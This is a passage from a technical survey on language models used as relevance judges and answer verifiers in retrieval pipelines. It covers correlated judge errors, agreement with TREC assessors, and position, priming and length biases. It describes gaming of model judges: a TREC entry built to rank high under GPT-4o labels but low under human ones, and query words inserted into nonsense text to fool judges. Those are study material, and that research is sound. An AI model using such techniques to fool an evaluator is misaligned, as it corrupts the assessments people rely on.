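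In the purest self-judging designs, one model does both jobs with the same amount of computation and the same information. The second reply is a little stronger when the model rescores old passages after a later search. Once a search has shown that Damien Chazelle directed *La La Land*, the model can give a higher score to a biography that it might have scored low in the first round. The new score then reflects some new information, but it will still carry over any misreading that the model repeats.

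Circularity doesn't imply that the model chooses passages badly. When Dietz and colleagues checked the UMBRELA rerankings against human labels, the rerankings had improved the results. A builder can therefore reasonably use a model's scores to select evidence, but needs some other source of labels to find out how good the selection is. (Experiments have also found that judges favour rankings by language models, as Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, report, but the circularity argument doesn't depend on any such bias.)

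### Shared errors

Circularity concerns the scoring of passages. A related problem arises when a model decides whether to accept a draft answer. Take 100 drafts, of which 50 are right, and a judge that accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, it lets through 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 75% of the time. Now suppose that the judge shares many of the answering model's mistakes and accepts 80% of the wrong drafts. It lets through 45 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and an accepted answer is right only 53% of the time. In general:

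share of accepted answers that are right = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Here *a* is the share of drafts that are right, *t* is the share of right drafts that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. When *t* and *f* are equal, the formula reduces to *a*, and acceptance gives no information about whether a draft is right.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement from using a judge the "verifier gain". It is 25 points for the first judge and about 3 for the second. They prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy, which can mislead. If 90% of drafts are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

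The result also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If only 20% of drafts are right, 43% of the answers the first judge accepts are right, compared with 22% for the second judge. A judge that looks dependable on easy questions may therefore accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones, even if t and f stay the same.

How much overlap in mistakes would produce an f of 80%? Suppose the judge accepts every mistake that it would have made itself and 30% of the others. If s is the share of the answering model's mistakes that the judge shares, then:

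f = s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

For f to reach 80%, s has to be about 71%. That much overlap is plausible when the same model drafts and checks the answer. A model that drafts "Los Angeles" from the film's article may well make the same inference when it checks the draft against that article.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks. The 60% leaves out questions that only one of the models got wrong, so it isn't s. If a judge would miss 70% of the questions that the answering model missed, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, s would be 42%. If half of all answers were right to begin with, about 60% of accepted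 answers would then be right. The figure for open-ended questions could be lower, since there are many more ways to be wrong, or higher if a misleading passage leads both models to the same answer.

The strongest argument for self-judging is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A finished Sudoku is quick to check, however long it took to solve, so a model could reject a wrong solution even if it would have made the same mistake when solving. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that judges helped most with logic and mathematics. Judges helped less with questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

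Retrieval-augmented questions fall between the two. Checking whether a biography gives Providence as a birthplace is easier than recalling the fact. But the answering model also had the biography, so the judge has an advantage only if it reads more carefully when checking than when answering. A prompt that requires the judge to find the supporting sentence might make it do so. Models trained to reason at length may benefit less from a separate check, because many of them already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-checking.

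Using an external judge, another obvious remedy, does not guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and "decision models", a different kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes.

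Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges and estimated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives the same answer. It also implies that, at that correlation, no number of judges would be worth five independent ones.

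### Repeated chances to stop

Luo (2026) points out in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* that the first "stop" ends the search, so stopping too early cuts off every later round. Wrongly continuing is easier to repair, because the judge can still stop a round later.

Suppose a question needs four rounds of retrieval, and after each of the first three the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly calling the evidence sufficient. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that the search stops too soon is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

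Independence is doubtful, however. The evidence after round two includes most of the evidence from round one, and the same model reads both. If the judge tends to err on the same questions every time, repeated looks add fewer new mistakes:

| How mistakes in different rounds are related | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same questions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 23% |
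| Independent | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| Never on the same question | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The second row is for a judge that repeats its first verdict in every round on a random half of the questions and judges each round afresh on the other half. Correlation also affects when false stops happen. In the top row, they all happen in round one, when the pipeline has the least evidence.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a drug repeatedly as patients join a trial. Their tests are correlated because each one includes all the earlier patients. If the drug has no effect and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives an overall false-alarm rate of 11% for three tests, 14% for five and 19% for ten. These rates are well below those for independent tests, but they keep rising with more tests, reaching 53% after a thousand.

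These figures all assume that the judge errs on 5% of all the insufficient evidence it could see, including evidence from rounds that an earlier stop would have prevented. If it instead wrongly stops 5% of the searches still running at each round, the three-round total is 14% whatever the correlation, because 95% of the remaining searches continue after each round. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which searches they counted.

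A false stop also isn't always unsafe, since the model may know the answer without the missing evidence. The 14% is the share of searches that end too early, and fewer may end with a wrong answer. In Luo's test, 27 of 69 early stops were unsafe. The problem isn't specific to self-judging, because the same calculation applies to an external judge that can stop the search after any round. A fixed budget avoids the problem but leads to unnecessary searches.

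Making the judge strict enough to cut the false-stop rate to 1.7% per round would keep the total over three rounds to about 5%, regardless of how errors are correlated between rounds. But a stricter judge will also miss more good opportunities to stop, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra rounds would add.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, offer a more elaborate reply, designed for stopping a model's reasoning rather than its searches. Their method works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and, after each chunk of reasoning, bets that a signal such as the stability of the model's answer will be above its own slow-moving average. If the signal has no upward tendency, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in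 20. Stopping at 20 dollars therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole run, however often the method checks the signal and however correlated the checks are.

This guarantee covers only the signal. If a model settles more and more firmly on the wrong answer, "Los Angeles", the signal really is rising, so stopping doesn't count as a false alarm. The method also needs at least nine steps to reach 20 dollars, because with the betting limits that Lee and colleagues use, the first bet is always zero and each later one can multiply the money by at most 1.5. A pipeline with a limit of five rounds would therefore never stop early.

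Other methods set the threshold using example questions. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) lets the user choose a tolerable error rate, such as the share of early answers that are wrong. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of stopping too early on well-posed questions. A guarantee about wrong answers is more useful to a builder than one about a signal, but it requires questions with known answers, which the model can't supply by judging itself. Lee and colleagues also object that the guarantee no longer holds when the new questions differ from the examples.

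## Comparisons with human relevance labels

TREC, which the US standards agency NIST runs, has long employed trained assessors to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Researchers can give a model the same queries and passages and compare its labels with the assessors'. They can also rank a set of search systems with each set of labels and check whether the rankings match. Models reproduce the ranking of systems much better than they reproduce individual labels, but a pipeline that filters facts depends on the individual labels.

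### Kappa and tau

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single labels, with a correction for luck. Suppose an assessor and a model each label the same 100 passages:

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: relevant** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **Assessor: not relevant** | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 74 passages. But if the model had handed out its 40 "relevant" labels at random, the expected agreement would still be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model covers:

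kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.43

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If a human assessor marks 70% of passages irrelevant, a judge that calls every passage irrelevant will agree with the assessor 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

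tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A set of 75 systems has 2,775 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order roughly 150 of those pairs differently.

### UMBRELA's prompt and results

The best-known model judge began at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where Thomas, Spielman and colleagues prompted a model to label search results (*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, 2023). Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues rebuilt the method as open-source software using GPT-4o (*UMBRELA*, 2024).

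UMBRELA's prompt defines four grades. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if it has an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The prompt instructs the model to consider the searcher's likely intent, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then give a final grade without explaining it.

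Upadhyay and colleagues ran this on TREC's Deep Learning track from 2019 to 2023. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on the four grades. It rose to between 0.42 and 0.50 when they merged grades 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so the invented judge above performs similarly to GPT-4o. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.94.

GPT-4o matched about 75% of the assessors' 0s, but only about 50% of their 1s, 30% of their 2s and 45% of their 3s. Many of these mismatches could be harmless if GPT-4o was only one grade off. But on the 2019 queries, it also gave a 0 to many passages that assessors had labelled 3, the top grade. When Upadhyay and colleagues read some of these passages, they sometimes agreed with the model. For example, an assessor had given a 3 to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people.

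These grades don't fit multi-hop questions well. In the *La La Land* example, the film's article names the director but not his birthplace, so it earns a 1. The two-grade kappa counts a 1 as not relevant, although the pipeline can't continue without that article. However, the choice of cut-off seems to make little difference to the agreement figure. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of model labels for 25 of the 2023 queries, mostly from teams competing to match the assessors. The entry with the best four-grade kappa, 0.286, ran UMBRELA's prompt on GPT-4o. Its two-grade kappa was 0.40 with the 1s counted as not relevant and 0.42 with them counted as relevant.

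### How poor labels produce good rankings

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, gave the same prompt to four other models. On the 2023 queries they got these results:

| Model | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, two grades | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.262 | 0.371 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.233 | 0.391 | 0.946 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.187 | 0.315 | 0.931 |
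| FLAN-T5-large | 0.062 | 0.209 | 0.868 |

(Farzi and Dietz copied the GPT-4o row from Upadhyay and colleagues, who used all 82 queries, and ran the other models on 25 of them. Small differences between GPT-4o and the rest therefore mean little.)

FLAN-T5-large has only 783 million parameters, and its agreement with human labels on exact grades was barely above chance. It still ranked the search systems almost as well as GPT-4o did, although its tau fell to 0.717 on the 2020 queries. Among the labels that Rahmani and colleagues collected, one entry based on Llama-3-8B had a tau of 0.944 even though its kappa for identifying "perfectly relevant" passages was exactly zero, probably because it never gave the top grade.

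Averaging explains most of this. Suppose a judge accepts a share *t* of the relevant passages it sees and a share *f* of the irrelevant ones. If a share *p* of a search system's results is truly relevant, the judge will measure the system's precision as:

measured precision = p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (t − f)

For the invented judge, t is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%, and f is 18 ÷ 70, or 26%. If 60% of a system's results are relevant, the judge will label about 54% of them relevant, and for a system with 50% relevant results it will label about 50% relevant. The judge roughly halves the gap, but the better system is still ahead. Any judge with t greater than f will rank the systems correctly given enough queries, however bad its individual labels are. A weaker judge needs more queries because it shrinks the gap further, making it easier for random noise to hide.

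This works only if the judge makes its mistakes evenly across systems. If one system's irrelevant passages happen to be the kind that fool the judge, f could be 50% for that system alone. With 50% relevant results, it would then measure about 62% and beat the system with 60%. The choice of measure can matter too. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which model labels gave similar rankings of systems by NDCG, but not by precision or recall in the top ten.

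*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* reports that single labels in that work also differed from the human ones. Such differences don't average out in a pipeline, which handles one question and perhaps ten passages at a time. If the judge rejects the biography that gives Chazelle's birthplace, a generous label on another question doesn't restore it. With the invented judge's error rates, each necessary passage has a 73% chance of passing the filter. If a question needs two passages and the errors are independent, both pass 54% of the time.

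The judge's rejections are still more reliable than its acceptances. In the example, 52 of its 60 "not relevant" labels (87%) match the assessor's, compared with 22 of its 40 "relevant" labels (55%). Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry in real labels from several models, which tended to overrate passages. A filter that relies on such a judge will therefore discard mostly irrelevant passages, but many of the passages it keeps will also be irrelevant.

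Farzi and Dietz recommend the larger models when individual labels matter, such as when the labels will train another system. The same advice should hold for filtering facts. They also found that Llama-3-8B gave an unusable reply about 1.7% of the time. Their software recorded a 0 whenever it couldn't find a grade, and a pipeline with that default would discard the passage without warning.

### The 2024 RAG track and the best systems

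TREC's 2024 RAG track was the first large trial of UMBRELA. Teams returned 100 web passages for each of 301 queries. The organisers used UMBRELA to label the results, and human assessors also labelled the results for 27 of the queries. Kendall's tau between the rankings of 75 entries under the two sets of labels was 0.89, and UMBRELA's developers concluded that its labels could replace fully manual ones.

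Clarke and Dietz disagreed. They pointed out that Faggioli and colleagues had already reached a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and had still warned against replacing people. They acknowledged that the new trial improved on this by using fresh queries, so the model couldn't have seen the human labels in training. But a few very weak entries can raise tau, since any judge can tell them from the good ones. Among the top 20 entries alone, Clarke and Dietz found a tau of only 0.51, meaning the two rankings ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. The entry UMBRELA ranked first came fifth with the assessors, and the assessors' first choice came sixth with UMBRELA. Some of this may be noise, given only 27 queries, but the formula above also predicts it, because the best systems differ by small amounts and an imperfect judge shrinks those differences.

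Clarke's team demonstrated the circularity problem in practice by building an entry to do far better under UMBRELA's labels than under human assessors' labels. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them all. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded ones in pairs, and the team sorted the results mainly by those comparisons. The entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'.

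The team's other entry shows that a model's judgments can still be useful. In that entry, a language model reranked the track's baseline results, which moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place based on the assessors' judgments and from 7th to 3rd based on UMBRELA's.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024) concluded in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that labels from language models rank the best systems unfairly. Researchers use tests of statistical significance to decide whether one system really beats another. With the models' labels, these tests very often produced significant differences that the human labels didn't support.

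### How well people agree with each other

Human assessors also disagree a great deal, so a kappa of 0.4 is not as poor as it sounds. Older studies measured this disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results between 0.30 and 0.49, and reports just 0.15 when the exercise was repeated with queries from the Deep Learning track. The invented judge's overlap with its assessor is 22 ÷ 48, or 0.46, which would be near the top of the earlier range for two people.

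System rankings also stay similar when human assessors disagree about which documents are relevant. In a study by Ellen Voorhees, the overlap between assessors' sets of relevant documents was 0.36, and the tau between the resulting system rankings was 0.89. Parry and colleagues found a tau of 0.90 with much lower overlap. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that a model judges like a person, since people who disagree about most of the relevant documents can also produce one.

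Voorhees also estimated a practical ceiling for search systems. If one person's labels serve as the answer key, another person's choices have about 65% precision and 65% recall (the share of the relevant documents found). *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports nearly the same figures for pairs of student assessors. The invented judge has 55% precision and 73% recall, so it accepts more documents than a typical second person would, but the difference isn't extreme.

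At Bing, Thomas and colleagues treated the person who typed the query as the only real authority on relevance, because that person knows what they were looking for, while a hired assessor has to guess. If assessors systematically misread what searchers want, collecting more of their labels won't correct the error. Judged by agreement with searchers, crowd workers did worst and closely supervised raters did better, but the model did better than any group of human labellers in the study.

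This is the best evidence in favour of model judges, and it means that some of the "errors" in the TREC comparisons are probably the assessor's mistakes. The Thai flag passage looks like one. But Thomas and colleagues used feedback from Bing searchers to choose both the model and the prompt, so their judge had been selected using outside labels, a step most self-judging pipelines skip.

The prompt can matter, too. Thomas and colleagues found that performance varied unpredictably with simple paraphrases of the prompt. Farzi and Dietz concluded that wording matters much less than the choice of model, though their own results do not fully support this. When they gave Llama-3-8B a simpler prompt, its four-grade kappa on the 2019 queries stayed at 0.108, but tau dropped from 0.894 to 0.786.

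In a pipeline that answers factual questions, disagreement among people only partly excuses a judge whose scores differ from human labels. People can reasonably disagree about which page best serves someone searching for "foods to lower cholesterol", but they have much less room to disagree about whether a biography gives Chazelle's birthplace. A judge that misses the birthplace has probably made a mistake.

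### Agreement figures from newer models

Most of the figures so far come from GPT-4o or weaker models, and results from 2026 are patchier. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with structured statements of what the searcher wants. The best kappa with one such prompt was 0.44, and that prompt needed examples of relevant and irrelevant documents as well as the query. On one set of TREC topics, the model's baseline was already 0.6, clearly above UMBRELA's range. A pipeline could similarly tell the judge exactly which fact is missing, much as S2G-RAG does for its searches, but it would need another source of labelled examples.

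OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has done fairly well on a related task, judging whether pictures match sentences. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) describes it as "close to an additional annotator without being interchangeable with one". On a second set of pictures, o3 was stricter than the human expert. The expert agreed with 83% of the matches o3 accepted, but o3 missed about a third of the matches the expert accepted. A filter this strict would let through little irrelevant material but discard a lot of relevant evidence. O3 was also cheap, at about six dollars for 6,554 labels.

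The least encouraging result concerns short facts, which are closer to what a knowledge-graph pipeline scores. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared how three people and a range of models, including GPT-5.4, judged which facts about a user were relevant to personalising a response. Average kappa was 0.43 among the people, 0.60 among the models, and only 0.30 between models and people. Each person marked around 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. The gap may be narrower for factual questions, such as where someone was born, because relevance is less a matter of taste there.

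Fröbe and colleagues found in 2025 that models also agree with each other more than with people when labeling search results. A builder who checks one model's relevance scores against another's may therefore see agreement even where a person would reject the passage. A few dozen human labels for the pipeline's own questions would be a better check. They would also show whether the judge keeps too much, as GPT-5.4 did, or discards too much, as o3 did with its pictures.

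## Experiments that change the order, length and wording of passages

Comparing a model's relevance scores with human labels shows how often the two differ, but seldom why, and sometimes the human label is wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by changing something that doesn't affect a passage's relevance, such as its position in the prompt. If the score changes, at least one of the two scores is wrong, and no human label is needed to show it.

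Yu and colleagues ran the fullest set of such experiments in 2026. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B on the TREC Deep Learning queries from 2019 and 2020, using versions of UMBRELA's prompt. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, but pipelines use judges of this size, such as the 3B Llama in S2G-RAG.

### How much small models overrate

Yu and colleagues first measured how the models behave on unaltered passages, one at a time, with "relevant" and "non-relevant" as the only labels:

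| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2019 | Overrated, 2020 | Underrated, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 2.8% |

These are shares of all passages, and they look milder than they are because most passages are irrelevant. Assessors gave one of the top two grades to only about 15% of the 2020 passages, according to the count in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025). This implies that Gemma accepted about 58% of all passages, and that fewer than a quarter of those it accepted were relevant. About a third of the passages accepted by Qwen, the best of the four by kappa, were relevant.

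On the four-grade scale, the models overrated 45–67% of passages. Most of these errors were small, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they collapsed the four grades into two than when they asked for a two-way label directly. A two-way label has no middle grade for a passage that is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Developers who need a yes or no may therefore get better results by asking for a grade and applying the cut-off in software.

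The models' probabilities for their labels did not help identify the mistakes. On the four-grade scale, average confidence was 0.90–0.99 when a model correctly labelled a passage relevant and 0.87–0.99 when it did so incorrectly. Without some form of calibration, dropping low-confidence labels would remove few of the errors.

### One pair in both orders

For the pairwise test, Yu and colleagues sorted each query's passages into "best", "acceptable" and "unacceptable", sampled 20 pairs from each combination of classes, and made the model choose a winner from each pair twice, once in each order.

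A model might be asked which of two passages is more relevant to the question of where Damien Chazelle was born. Passage A is a biography that gives Providence, and passage B describes the filming of *La La Land* in Los Angeles. The first call lists A before B, and the model picks the first passage. The second call reverses the order. If the model now picks the second passage, it has chosen A both times, and A wins. If it picks the first passage again, it has chosen a different passage in each call.

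Yu and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues before them, counted such contradictions as ties. On the 2019 queries they found:

| Model | Right both times | Contradictory | Wrong both times | Right when the verdicts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% |

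Across both years, the models gave contradictory judgments on 24–45% of pairs and were right on 85–93% of the rest. The 24% figure, for Llama on the 2020 queries, is probably a misprint, since its row adds up to only 94% and 30% would bring the total to 100%. Even when comparing a "best" passage with an "unacceptable" one, the models gave contradictory judgments on nearly a third of pairs.

In a contradictory pair, exactly one of the two calls is right. The accuracy of a single call is therefore the share of pairs judged correctly both times plus half the share of contradictory pairs, or between 72% and 77% for all four models. Qwen appears much more accurate than Llama when the verdicts agree, mostly because it contradicts itself on more of the pairs it would otherwise get wrong.

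The reason for calling a contradiction a tie is that a model with a real preference should keep it when the passages trade places. A little algebra shows what this takes for granted. Let g be how much more relevant the model rates A than B, and let b be the bonus it gives to whichever passage comes first:

- with A first, the model picks A if g + b > 0
- with B first, the model picks A if g − b > 0

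The verdicts contradict each other whenever g, the difference the model registers between the passages, is smaller in size than b, the effect of position. If b is small, g must be close to zero, and "tie" is a fair description. If b is large, the model may have registered a considerable difference that the effect of position outweighed.

The confidence figures support the second reading. In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders. A model that rated the passages equally and had little position bias would have given probabilities near 0.5 in both orders. A contradiction is therefore good evidence that the verdict is unreliable, but weak evidence that the model rates the passages equally. Yu and colleagues also interpret a tie as the model overrating the worse passage, though it could just as well have underrated the better one.

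If the pipeline can read token probabilities, it may be able to settle some of these pairs by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. Suppose A gets a probability of 0.99 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. The log-odds are about 4.6 and −2.9, and their average of 0.8 corresponds to a 70% probability for A. Averaging cancels the bonus for coming first if that bonus is the same size in both orders, which Yu and colleagues didn't test.

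### Position in a longer list

In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the top 20 passages for each query and moved the relevant one through every position. Three existing models trained for reranking did worse when the relevant passage came late in the list. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because models tend to give more attention to early text, and because relevant passages are mostly near the top in the usual training data, so rerankers learn to treat early passages as relevant.

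Their remedy, DebiasFirst, retrains a 7-billion-parameter model on lists in which every passage appears in many positions, and gives extra weight to rare moves such as last place to first. The table shows average NDCG@10, here out of 100, over ten datasets:

| Reranker | Search engine's order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without any shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| FIRST | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 |
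| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

RankZephyr shows that randomly shuffling passages during training already removes most of the harm caused by their order. DebiasFirst reduces what remains, but it did slightly worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was among the first three.

Rerankers without this training can lose more. *ResRank* (2026) reports that its own reranker scored over 6 points lower on average when the input order was reversed, and that a random order gave a score in between. Li and colleagues tested the whole-pool method, in which a model repeatedly picks the best and worst of all the remaining candidates. They found that reversing and shuffling the starting order each lowered NDCG@10 for all three models they tried, by up to 0.131 on a scale of 0 to 1.

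These drops after shuffling partly overstate the harm from the bias. The search engine's order contains real information, so a reranker that relies on it will often be right, and shuffling removes that information. The bias does harm when the search engine puts the crucial passage near the bottom, which is also when reranking is most needed. If the search engine ranks Chazelle's biography ninth, for example, a judge that mostly confirms the existing order is unlikely to move it up.

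The direction of the bias can also vary. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters rank films and books for users. Llama-3.2-3B tended to rank films higher when they appeared later in the list. When the models received the same 25 candidates in 20 different orders, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was only 0.58 to 0.70, which means that two rankings of the same candidates disagreed on 15–21% of pairs.

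(The order of facts can also change the answer that a model writes, which is a separate matter from how it scores them.)

### Earlier passages shift later labels

Pipelines often have the model label several passages in one prompt to reduce the number of calls. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the early passages in such a batch affect the labels of later ones, an effect called threshold priming that earlier studies had found in human assessors. They placed the same passages, which assessors had graded 2, after either four passages graded 3 or four graded 0.

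On a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave later passages an average relevance score of 0.88 when they followed excellent passages and 1.74 when they followed irrelevant ones. Across all ten queries, the averages were about 1.1 and 1.7, and with eight passages in each part they were 1.3 and 2.1. Scores from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B shifted in the same direction. Llama-2-70B's scores did too in short batches, but the effect reversed in the longest batches, and the reversal was barely statistically significant.

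A shift of more than half a grade can change which passages get through a filter that keeps everything graded 2 or higher. The judge would also tend to be more lenient after a failed search, because the batch then opens with irrelevant passages, and this is when the pipeline should reject everything and search again.

Newer models seem to have some of the same tendency. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance, and the other two models behaved similarly. Part of that gap would appear even without bias, because the 29 proposals other than the rejected one include a slightly higher share of good ones. This effect alone could produce a gap of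 up to 1/29, or 3.4 points. The measured gap was 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so the previous verdict probably has some influence, but it may be small.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the overall effect of batching by having models label 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then reassigning the items to new random batches. The tasks were rating harmful comments, marking short answers and rating reviews, so the results are only indirect evidence about relevance scoring. On the first two tasks, a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions for five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and 6–15% for four models of 14 to 32 billion. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4% for the smaller models. On reviews, which are easy to rate, a new batch changed only 3–4% of decisions. Relevance scoring is probably closer to the harder tasks,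 because people often disagree about relevance.

To find out how this influence works, Xie and Alanwar edited the models' output partway through. Replacing the verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the texts with that batch's texts changed 9–26%. The models' own earlier labels therefore affect their decisions, as do the passages, and one early mistake can carry over to later items.

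Accuracy figures would have shown almost none of these changes. AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate positive from negative items, changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 when the smaller models judged items in batches instead of one at a time. Some items' scores rose and others fell, so the changes tended to cancel out, much as errors in relevance labels do when researchers rank search systems.

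Asking for several judgments about one item in a single call can also reduce accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), checking several criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to mark a criterion as met. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A small judge that returns a relevance label, a summary and a confidence score together, as in the evidence-pool design, may have the same weakness.

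### Summaries and longer versions

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of length by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write a summary and an expanded version of each passage. They also had it write versions in the active and passive voice. Gemini then checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

Switching passages between active and passive voice made no systematic difference to their labels. Summaries got lower labels from all four models. Expansion raised the labels of passages that had started low and sometimes lowered those of passages that had started high. The expansion result needs some caution because the researchers had selected passages by the label the model first gave them, and passages selected for a low or high label tend to get a less extreme one any time they are labeled again. The active and passive versions went through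 the same selection, so they serve as a rough control for this effect.

A lower label for a summary may be correct, because a summary can keep the overall meaning and still drop the one detail that the question asks for, and Gemini was checking its own work. Mohtadi and colleagues compared summaries with full passages using human labels as the standard. On the 2020 queries, GPT-4o gave a grade of 0 to 57% of full passages and 61% of summaries of about 80 tokens, while the human assessors gave it to 68% of passages. The shorter text therefore slightly reduced GPT-4o's overrating, and its agreement with the assessors hardly changed.

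Llama-3.1-8B was erratic on the same queries. It gave a grade of 0 to 54% of full passages, 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token summaries. The passages themselves cannot explain the rise from 30% to 63% when the summaries got 40 tokens longer. With a judge like this, a builder who starts summarising passages to save tokens would have to choose the relevance cut-off again.

### Query words in irrelevant text

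A search engine retrieves many passages because they contain the query's words. If those words also raise the judge's relevance scores, the judge will tend to rate the search engine's irrelevant results as relevant.

Alaofi and colleagues, in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), tested whether nine models from four companies would grade an irrelevant passage as relevant if it contained the query. They made nonsense passages by drawing 100 random words from a collection of American English, then inserted the query at a random point. The correct grade for all of these passages is 0. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them the top grade. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake far less often, especially when the rest of the passage was nonsense. All the models made more mistakes on real but irrelevant passages, though the wrong grade was usually a 1.

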